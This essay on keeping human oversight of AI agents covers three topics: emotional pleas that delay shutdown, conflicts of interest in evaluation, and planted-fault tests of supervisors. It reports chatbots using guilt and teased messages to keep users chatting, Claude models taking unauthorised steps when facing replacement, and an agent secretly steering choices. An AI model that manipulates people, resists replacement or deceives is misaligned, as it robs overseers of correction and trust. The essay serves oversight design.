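A machine can arouse feelings too, particularly when someone is about to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded with a scripted plea that began "No! Please do not switch me off!" and in which it said it was scared.

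Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The gap is 28 percentage points, though with groups this small the true figure could be from about 13 to 42. Those who switched the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not. The delay depended on how the robot had talked earlier.

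| Earlier conversation | Average wait after a plea | Average wait without a plea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly, with jokes and personal remarks | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People hesitated longest with the businesslike robot, though Horstmann and colleagues had expected the friendly one to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of it, and that people needed time to make sense of this. Hesitation times with the businesslike robot varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. If the result holds, a sudden plea from a normally terse coding agent could delay a supervisor more than one from a friendly agent.

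Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Other reasons were more ordinary, such as a fear of pressing something wrong. The robot was doing no harm and switching it off was optional, so the experiment cannot show how many people would leave on a machine that was deleting files. Even so, 70% of those who heard the robot's plea switched it off.

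People also read feelings into machines that don't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to follow their work. Most described the arm as dying when its motors all cut out at once, but as going to sleep when it folded up slowly first. The slower shutdown seems kinder to the user, but it also made the arm seem more likeable and more alive, which might make people more reluctant to switch it off next time. It would also waste time in an emergency.

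### Emotional messages from chatbots

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, already use emotional language to delay people who want to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,000 farewells to chatbots on five popular apps, and 37% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used no such tactics in its replies to another 200 farewells.

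They then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds. They stayed 42 seconds if the reply included "Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 seconds if the chatbot said there was one more thing it wanted to say.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished message, and anger led some people to write back and object. Guilt did not explain the delays, at least when people had known the chatbot only briefly. Among people who kept writing after the needy message, 54% answered politely, and one person who had already said they were leaving kept reassuring the chatbot.

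Leaving a chat differs from stopping an agent mid-task, and a supervisor who knows that damage is under way may be less patient. But even a short delay can add to the damage. An agent that sends one wrong payment a second would send 26 more during the delay caused by the needy message. The experiment also suggests that a hint of withheld information may delay a supervisor longer than an appeal for pity.

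Emotional language may also affect how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), some participants helped or comforted a chatbot because its expressions of emotion made them sympathetic, while others saw no reason to comfort a program. One participant mentioned that the chatbot expressed regret over its errors. A supervisor who feels sorry for an apologetic agent might correct it less firmly, even though an apology, like fluent wording, is no evidence that the next answer will be better. However, helping a chatbot, as some of these participants did, is different from letting its errors pass.

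### Attachment to a retired model

Attachment can also affect the decision to withdraw a system. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and in August it replaced the model with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it; some expressed both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify a much larger set of posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or quality,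 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

Everyone in these samples had chosen to post under a protest hashtag, so the figures do not measure how common attachment is among ordinary users. Even among these posters, attachment was only one of several motives. Someone whose business relied on GPT-4o, for example, had reason to object without being fond of it.

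Some researchers consider the attachment itself a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that a provider may keep an older model to avoid a backlash, even if it has known safety weaknesses. The restoration of GPT-4o shows that users' protests can reverse a withdrawal, though those users had practical complaints as well as emotional ones. Whoever makes such a decision should give weight to the users' loss, which longer notice or a better replacement can reduce, but should not treat their affection as evidence that the model is safe to keep.

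### Sympathy and moral concern

Contagion, sympathy and moral concern can each make a supervisor hesitate. Contagion is taking on the emotion that an agent's messages seem to express, for example becoming frightened because they sound frightened. Sympathy is feeling sorry for the agent. Moral concern is the belief that stopping the agent might wrong something with interests of its own, and a person can hold it without feeling anything.

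Hesitating for that last reason is not in itself a sign of bias. Whether AI systems have interests is an open question, and a careful person may give the possibility some weight. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, about a model the company retired in January 2026, lists possible risks to the welfare of models alongside risks to safety and the drawbacks for users who value a particular model. Keeping these considerations separate makes it easier to see which ones support a given decision.

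Supervisors can check whether they would still hesitate if the machine's message were neutral. Horstmann's participants faced the same kind of robot with or without the plea, yet almost nobody spared the silent one. If they had believed that such robots have interests, that belief should have led them to spare the silent robot too. Someone who took the plea as genuine might reasonably have treated it as evidence, but the experimenters had written it. A language model can likewise produce a plea because it has learned from text in which people plead.

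Safety is another reason not to let a plea settle the matter. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in tests, some Claude models took harmful or unauthorised steps when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A supervisor who feels moral concern for an agent can often still stop it promptly. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its retired models. A team can similarly save an agent's files and conversation, pause it, and discuss afterwards whether to restart it. Damage done by an agent left running may be harder to undo than a pause.

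### Stopping rules, neutral messages and distance

Writing a stopping rule in advance lets a team decide when to stop an agent before anyone is alarmed by it, reassured by it or fond of it. The rule should name an observable event, the action to take and the person who may take it. For example, whoever is on duty must pause the agent if it tries to write outside the project folder or repeats a failed payment. A full shutdown, which disrupts more work, might require a second event or a named manager's decision. Designing the pause to disrupt little work limits the harm from a false alarm.

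The evidence for such rules is indirect. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were ordered to give a robot the strongest electric shock, or to smash a small robot with a hammer. Everyone complied, though the shocks made people uneasy. The robots and tasks differed from those in the switch-off experiment, and people may obey an experimenter more readily than a manual. Still, the contrast with the optional switch-off suggests that a clear instruction reduces hesitation.

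Following a stopping rule is dangerous if the rule is wrong, so the rule should say when someone must pause the agent and leave them free to pause it in other cases. Anyone who overrides the rule should record a reason. The team can also log how long people take to act once the rule applies, since a growing delay is a sign of hesitation that might otherwise go unnoticed.

Neutral wording removes some of the emotion from the supervisor's decision. "Conversion paused at file 14 of 20; last backup 10:42" is better than "I'm so sorry, I was nearly finished!" But designers should keep the consequences in the message. If stopping now would leave a database unreadable, the supervisor needs to know at once. Urgent events also need a fixed severity label, because a uniformly calm style could make a serious fault look routine. The original messages should stay in the log, where an odd outburst may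 help someone diagnose a fault.

Some decisions can wait, such as whether to restart an agent or retire a model. Someone who has not taken part in the conversation with the agent can make these, after reading the log, the rule and a short written account from the people who have. This protects the decision-maker from the agent's pleas and from much of the influence of their colleagues' emotions, but it takes time and loses some context. For example, the person who worked with the agent may know that an alarming command was part of an agreed test, and should include that in the written account. When damage is already under way, the person working with the agent should pause it without waiting for anyone.

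## Judging a system when the judge gains from its approval

Someone who took no part in an incident can decide calmly whether to restart an agent or withdraw a model, but may still benefit from a particular decision. An engineer may need the agent to meet a deadline, and an outside tester may hope that the agent's developer will hire them again. Each has a conflict of interest, a stake in the outcome that could bias what should be an impartial judgement. The conflict exists even if the judgement turns out to be sound.

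Someone who gains from a system's approval may knowingly hide its faults, or may sincerely reach the conclusion that suits them. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes this second, unintended bias as widespread, even among well-meaning professionals. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how compromised they have become. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because the threat of prison may deter someone who knows they are lying but not someone who believes they are telling the truth.

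Unintended bias often works through uneven scrutiny, as people question welcome evidence less than unwelcome evidence. Suppose a team tests an agent before release, using a test that a safe agent passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the agent passes, the team accepts the result, but if it fails, the team suspects a glitch and runs the test again.

| Rule | Safe agent passes | Unsafe agent passes |
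| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 90% | 20% |
| Repeat a failed test up to twice, stop at the first pass | 99.9% | 49% |
| Always do three runs and go by the majority | 97% | 10% |

The second rule more than doubles an unsafe agent's chance of passing, even though nobody falsifies anything and tests do sometimes fail for trivial reasons. The third rule uses the same test and is much safer, but the team has to adopt it before seeing the first result.

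### Auditors and hired advisers

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which accounting rules did not settle the answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

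The gap is modest, and chance alone would produce one that large about four times in a hundred. But the manipulation was weak. The auditors had no real client, and nobody paid them more for a favourable answer. They also had reason to be strict, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form gave the study's subject as "Auditor independence and bias".

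This experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their own answers. A second experiment tested private judgements, using 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave their own valuations of the company to the experimenter alone. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of impartial experts. On average, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

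The advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. The two groups were $7.8 million apart, while the advisers' own estimates of the influence added up to only about $1 million. In a third, similar experiment, 57% of advisers bet they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

The bonus for accuracy was small, and some advisers may have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel that pressure even more. More surprisingly, paying advisers a flat fee did not detectably reduce their bias. Some advisers earned a fixed $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for more business, but all three groups leaned towards their clients. Each group had only about nine advisers on each side, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of pay. Even so,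 cancelling a reviewer's bonus may not make them impartial if they still work for the team whose product they review.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest field test of a remedy took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly auditor's report on their emissions. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative for two years on 473 plants in two industrial regions.

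About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the normal system. For the rest, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate.

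The normal system produced very poor information. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

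Across all pollutants, auditors in the normal system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this to about 5%. Better auditors can't explain the change, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the reformed one.

Emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to cut emissions because they face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few very high readings at plants in the normal system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo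 and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Copying only one part is unlikely to produce an 80% fall, because the parts reinforce one another. Re-checks provide only a weak incentive if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and a generous flat fee achieves little if the plant can add a secret payment.

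An auditor who reports a reading that nobody took knows it is false. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate falsification than about the sincere bias of Moore's advisers. A second person could also check the auditors' readings by measuring again with the same equipment, which is often impossible for a judgement that a system is safe enough.

### Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX

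A regulator can let a company choose its auditor, or go further and let the company's own staff do part of the assessment. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization, some employees on Boeing's payroll check on the agency's behalf whether Boeing's designs meet the rules.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

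Congressional staff later obtained a survey that Boeing had carried out among its delegated employees in November 2016, at the height of the certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that more than 520 people took part and that 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% had experienced it in more than one situation. The causes they mentioned included heavy workloads, the schedule and confusion about their double role. Boeing's chief executive stressed that 97% understood how to report pressure, but 29% were worried about what would happen if they did.

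The committee also documented cases in which delegated employees knew something important and, as far as it could find, did not tell the FAA:

- In 2013, one of them agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would raise costs and lead to more scrutiny and pilot training.
- Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.
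- In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, which became the central factors in both crashes.
- One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that did not work.

Not all of this broke the FAA's rules. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and a survey of perceived pressure can't show that pressure caused the crashes. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It attributed much of the failure to weak guidance and poor communication, which left the FAA without a full understanding of Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. But it concluded that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's delegated employees were independent enough.

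Public officials can come under pressure too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that some FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of FAA staff, 34% of respondents named fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report safety issues. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the aircraft was being recertified after the crashes.

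These problems have been hard to fix. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged that delegated employees had faced undue pressure or interference. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 still heard doubts, including from delegated employees, about whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect people from retaliation. A member of the Senate Commerce Committee said in a statement on the panel's work that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but that interference continued. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

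### Users, developers and outside evaluators of AI

The same conflicts arise with AI at three levels, starting with the ordinary user. A programmer who supervises a coding agent has a stake in approving its work if the employer sets a weekly target for finished changes. Objecting to a change takes time and delays the target, while a fault that surfaces in six months may be someone else's problem. On a Friday afternoon, with 18 of the week's 20 changes done, the programmer may honestly believe that thin test results are good enough. An employer can weaken this incentive by also counting objections that prove correct toward the target.

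The stakes are higher for a developer's employees who assess its product and hold shares in the company. If a delayed release lowers the share price by 5%, an employee with $500,000 in shares loses $25,000 on paper. Most of the harm from releasing an unsafe system would fall on other people. Selling the shares would remove that financial stake, but the employee would still be working for one side, as Moore's flat-fee advisers were. A company that publishes research on its own product, as Anthropic did in its test of human approval, may have the same conflict.

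Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models and when it will hold them back, usually leave the release decision to the company itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This separates the people who assess a model from those who decide on its release, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

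Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew attention to conditions inside these companies. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk. In October, Digital Market Reports covered the departure of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

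Robinson's criticism is the more relevant to conflicts of interest, because Robinson had been responsible for the public reports on the models' safety. It is still weak evidence that those reports were biased. People who resign over safety usually give up income, which suggests they are sincere, but they could be mistaken. OpenAI, meanwhile, has an obvious interest in its own reply. Successive drafts of the reports would be much better evidence, because they would show whether managers had softened any findings. Resignations also change who does the next assessment, so if the most worried assessors leave, the verdicts may become more favourable even though nobody's standards have changed.

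Outside evaluators don't depend on the developer for a salary, but they need its permission to test an unreleased model. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has said that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers can't tell from the published text alone whether OpenAI changed the findings. A developer that dislikes a report can also offer the evaluator less time or information next time, and an evaluator can anticipate this without being threatened.

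A developer that can choose its evaluator can get an unsafe model approved even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would each pass an unsafe model 20% of the time, independently of one another. A developer that goes from one to the next and publishes the first favourable report will get one 49% of the time. A public register that lists every evaluation before it begins would expose this.

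Some proposals would give outsiders a larger role. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for auditors with deep and secure access to information that developers don't make public. Access is necessary, but Gujarat's auditors already had it. They also had to meet technical standards, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. False reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

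### What insiders can do better

Independent judges often know a system less well than the people with the largest stake in it. In 2016, when the FAA did not yet fully understand how MCAS worked, a Boeing employee raised the problems of repeated activation and faulty sensor data. An outsider might have missed them. An AI developer's staff can also examine training data, earlier versions and internal logs, and can start testing before a model is finished. If the release is three weeks away, they may be the only people who can test the model in time.

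Insiders also suffer if the product fails. By the end of 2019, Boeing had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage, and the MAX was still out of service in September 2020, 18 months after regulators grounded it. Some accounting researchers argue that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation can offset the temptation to please a client. Moore and colleagues are sceptical, because the rewards for approval are immediate and certain, while the penalties come later, if at all. The MAX fits their view, but people study it because it went wrong. The inspector general noted that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, part of which it built while relying on delegated staff.

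There is a strong case for using insiders to find faults, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether a known fault should delay a release, because that decision depends less on inside knowledge and more on how someone weighs the company's costs against other people's safety. The developer is also partly responsible for the shortage of time, since it sets the release date and can give outsiders access earlier.

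### Separate roles and independent payment

Separating roles means that the person who judges a system does not build it, sell it or have a target that depends on its approval. This is the most direct remedy for unintended bias, because it removes the stake instead of asking people to ignore it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suspect that nothing less will eliminate the bias. The separation has to include rewards, so an assessor should not receive a bonus like the one Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer, who received stock options after the aircraft's first flight as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

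In a small company, everyone may have a stake in a system's approval. Two teams could then assess each other's agents, although they may be lenient if each knows that the other will assess its agents in turn. Someone from outside the company could make the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

A stronger safeguard would be for developers to pay into a fund run by a regulator, which would assign evaluators at random. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and Gujarat provides good evidence that such an arrangement can work as part of a package of reforms. In Gujarat, though, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all using standard methods. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator would meet the same few developers repeatedly and might still want to stay on good terms with them. The regulator would also have to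 guarantee evaluators access to the models, or a developer could still punish an evaluator by withholding it.

### Re-checks

Re-checks take less work than a full second assessment, because a small random sample can be enough to change behaviour. Suppose a colleague re-checks 20% of a programmer's approvals, the same share as in Gujarat, and finds every fault in that sample. If the programmer approved five faulty changes in a month, the colleague has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the programmer approved only one, the chance is 20%. Random re-checks will therefore expose regular carelessness quickly but will probably miss a single disastrous approval, so decisions that could cause serious harm need a re-check every time.

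Whoever re-checks an assessment should, like an outside reader, start from the evidence, and should not report to the same manager as the first assessor. Repeating an AI model's tests is fairly easy if the developer has kept the model, the questions and the settings. The conclusion that a risk is acceptable is harder to re-check, because no instrument can measure acceptability. A second assessor can at least check whether the conclusion follows from the results, and whether anyone dropped a test that went badly without saying so.

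### Protected reporting

A reporting channel is useful when someone already knows about a fault, as at Boeing in 2016. It does little about unintended bias, because a person who believes that all is well has nothing to report. Reports also have to reach someone whose own interests don't discourage them from acting. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned the general manager of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures under schedule pressure. He recommended halting production temporarily. The general manager replied the next morning, but it took more than five weeks to arrange a meeting, and production continued to rise. Pierson took early retirement that August.

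The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. But the person who received his warning was also responsible for output, which is a common weakness. A company can avoid this by sending safety reports to a board member or regulator as well as to the manager concerned.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against employees who report certain dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But in a team of five, a manager may easily guess who sent an anonymous report. Given the results of the 2016 survey at Boeing, employers could ask staff two separate questions each year: whether they know how to report a concern, and whether they would feel safe doing so.

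### Disclosure

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy, since people only have to declare their stake. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) say in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that reforms of corporate governance and rules on auditor independence are based on the assumption that disclosure reduces bias.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can harm the person being advised. They had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had looked more closely. Advisers who were paid more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more if it was high suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew of the conflict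 discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off.

One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Another is that they expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. Martin, summarising an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports the same concern about auditors, and adds that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict even when they know about it. The coin experiment involved strangers who gave one-off advice and had no reputation to protect, so professionals may behave better.

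Conflicts of interest need to be disclosed, because nobody can deal with a conflict they don't know about. Disclosure works best when it goes to someone who can do more than discount the advice. A manager who learns that an assessor holds shares in the product, for example, can appoint someone else or order a re-check before the release. Readers don't have those options, and if they learn that an evaluator needed the developer's approval to publish, they have no way to tell how much to adjust the conclusions.

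## Testing supervisors with planted faults

An organisation can test how well its supervisors catch faults by planting a known fault in the work they check and seeing whether they object.

Confidence, inspection coverage and approval rates don't show whether supervisors catch faults. Programmers can be confident in code that has a hidden defect, and inspectors can look at nearly everything and still miss faults. A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers or from people who click without reading. A planted fault distinguishes these cases because someone knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic used one when it showed its testers a dangerous command, which most of them approved.

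### How to plant a fault

Planted faults should resemble those the system really produces, so the best source is a record of past incidents and near misses. Some should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human supervisors may not share this weakness, but a team that plants only wrong statements won't learn whether they do. With a coding agent, a team might delete a check on users' permissions in one change and put a wrong formula in another.

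A planted fault must do no damage if the supervisor misses it. One way to ensure this is to change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did. A software team can plant faults in a copy of the code that cannot reach customers, and have someone other than the reviewer list the faults and remove them afterwards. Tests with real objects need more care. America's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs covert tests in which people try to smuggle prohibited items through airport checkpoints. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, the agency warns the local police on the morning of the test but gives the checkpoint officers no notice.

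Supervisors should know that they will be tested with planted faults, but not when. Choosing the times at random is safest, since people soon come to expect a fault that appears every Monday.

The record should show why the supervisor objected as well as whether they did. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on scientific code, using 65 planted defects and 69 changes without planted defects. One AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defects and named the planted defect as its reason in 44 of those cases. In the other two, it stopped a bad change by luck. The changes without planted defects reveal false alarms, but someone has to examine each objection before counting it as false. In this test, most of the objections to those changes pointed out real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

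If a supervisor doesn't respond to a planted fault, that should count as a miss. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report that calculated its pass rate only from the checks that produced a result, so any check that had stopped running was left out of the total.

Supervisors should learn soon after each planted fault whether they caught it. Constant feedback that nothing was wrong can make people more reluctant to object, but giving feedback only on planted faults avoids this. Supervisors should then review the item again with the planted fault removed, because it may also contain a real one.

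Supervisors are not always to blame when they miss a planted fault. In a 2008 report on covert tests, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, noted that failures can also come from equipment that doesn't detect an item or from the screening procedures. Similarly, an attentive programmer can't object to a dangerous script if the prompt shows only its name. Someone then needs the authority to fix the prompt. Defense Daily reports that TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a formal process since 2015, but the process had resolved none of them by September 2018.

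### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have the longest experience with planted faults. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again without it. If not, staff search the bag. A screener who fails to respond in time gets a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. American screeners whose monthly score is too low may have to retrain, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), though the pass mark is secret.

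Some evidence suggests that the fakes improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that used them detected more threats than airports that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and the American performance data are classified.

Becker's group also tested the idea in the laboratory. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and 20% of the displays contained one of these targets. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays, each with a target, which raised the share to 40%. On the ordinary displays, the students caught 74% of the targets, up from 69%. Most of the gain came from whichever letter the researchers planted more often.

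| | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter in 80% of the planted displays | 71% | 79% |
| Letter in 20% of the planted displays | 67% | 70% |

Chance could explain the second increase. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggests that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. Planting therefore seems to teach people what to look for more than it makes them more careful in general. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students did not catch more by flagging everything.

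These experiments don't show how large the benefit is at an airport. The researchers planted a target in a quarter of all displays, far more often than airports do. But real bombs are so rare that even a few fakes greatly increase the number of threats a screener sees.

The system's value as a measure is better established. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which they found 79% of the real items on average. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore reflect real detection to some degree, but they overstate it, because screeners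 caught fakes more often than real items.

One reason is that some of the planted images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 24% of the images in a sample rated by screeners had visible artefacts. Another reason may be familiarity. At Buser's airport, the average score rose over the four years to around 90%, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had come to know the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Once most screeners score that highly, the test can hardly be used to distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

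According to HSToday, GAO found that American airports sent in incomplete test results every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

### Human reviewers at AI companies

Other industries also test people with known cases. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, and face sanctions if they don't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, proposes similar tests for staff who review AI agents' work inside the companies that develop the agents. Apollo has already planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper reports finding no published test of the human reviewers who receive the monitors' warnings. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were approving ordinary prompts rather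 than reviewing such warnings. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it carries out such tests, but the lack of published tests of these reviewers is real.

A company can test its reviewers by placing faults directly in their queues, or test the whole system by placing faults in the agent's work. The second method also tests whether anything brings the fault to a reviewer's attention, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see less than 0.01% of agents' activity at these companies.

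They would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and count how many the decision-makers reject. That is harder, because experts may disagree about whether a proposal is flawed. In one trial they cite, people had an AI agent with secret instructions to favour a particular option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent.

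### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted faults. Someone who misses one fault in ten would still do this about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3 ÷ n after n faults without a miss. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of faults would therefore take about 300 planted faults with no misses.

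When the reviewer misses some faults, the number needed depends on the catch rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error, e:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 planted faults. Estimating it to within five points takes 384. A comparison between two conditions, such as morning and afternoon, is less precise. With 96 faults in each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 points.

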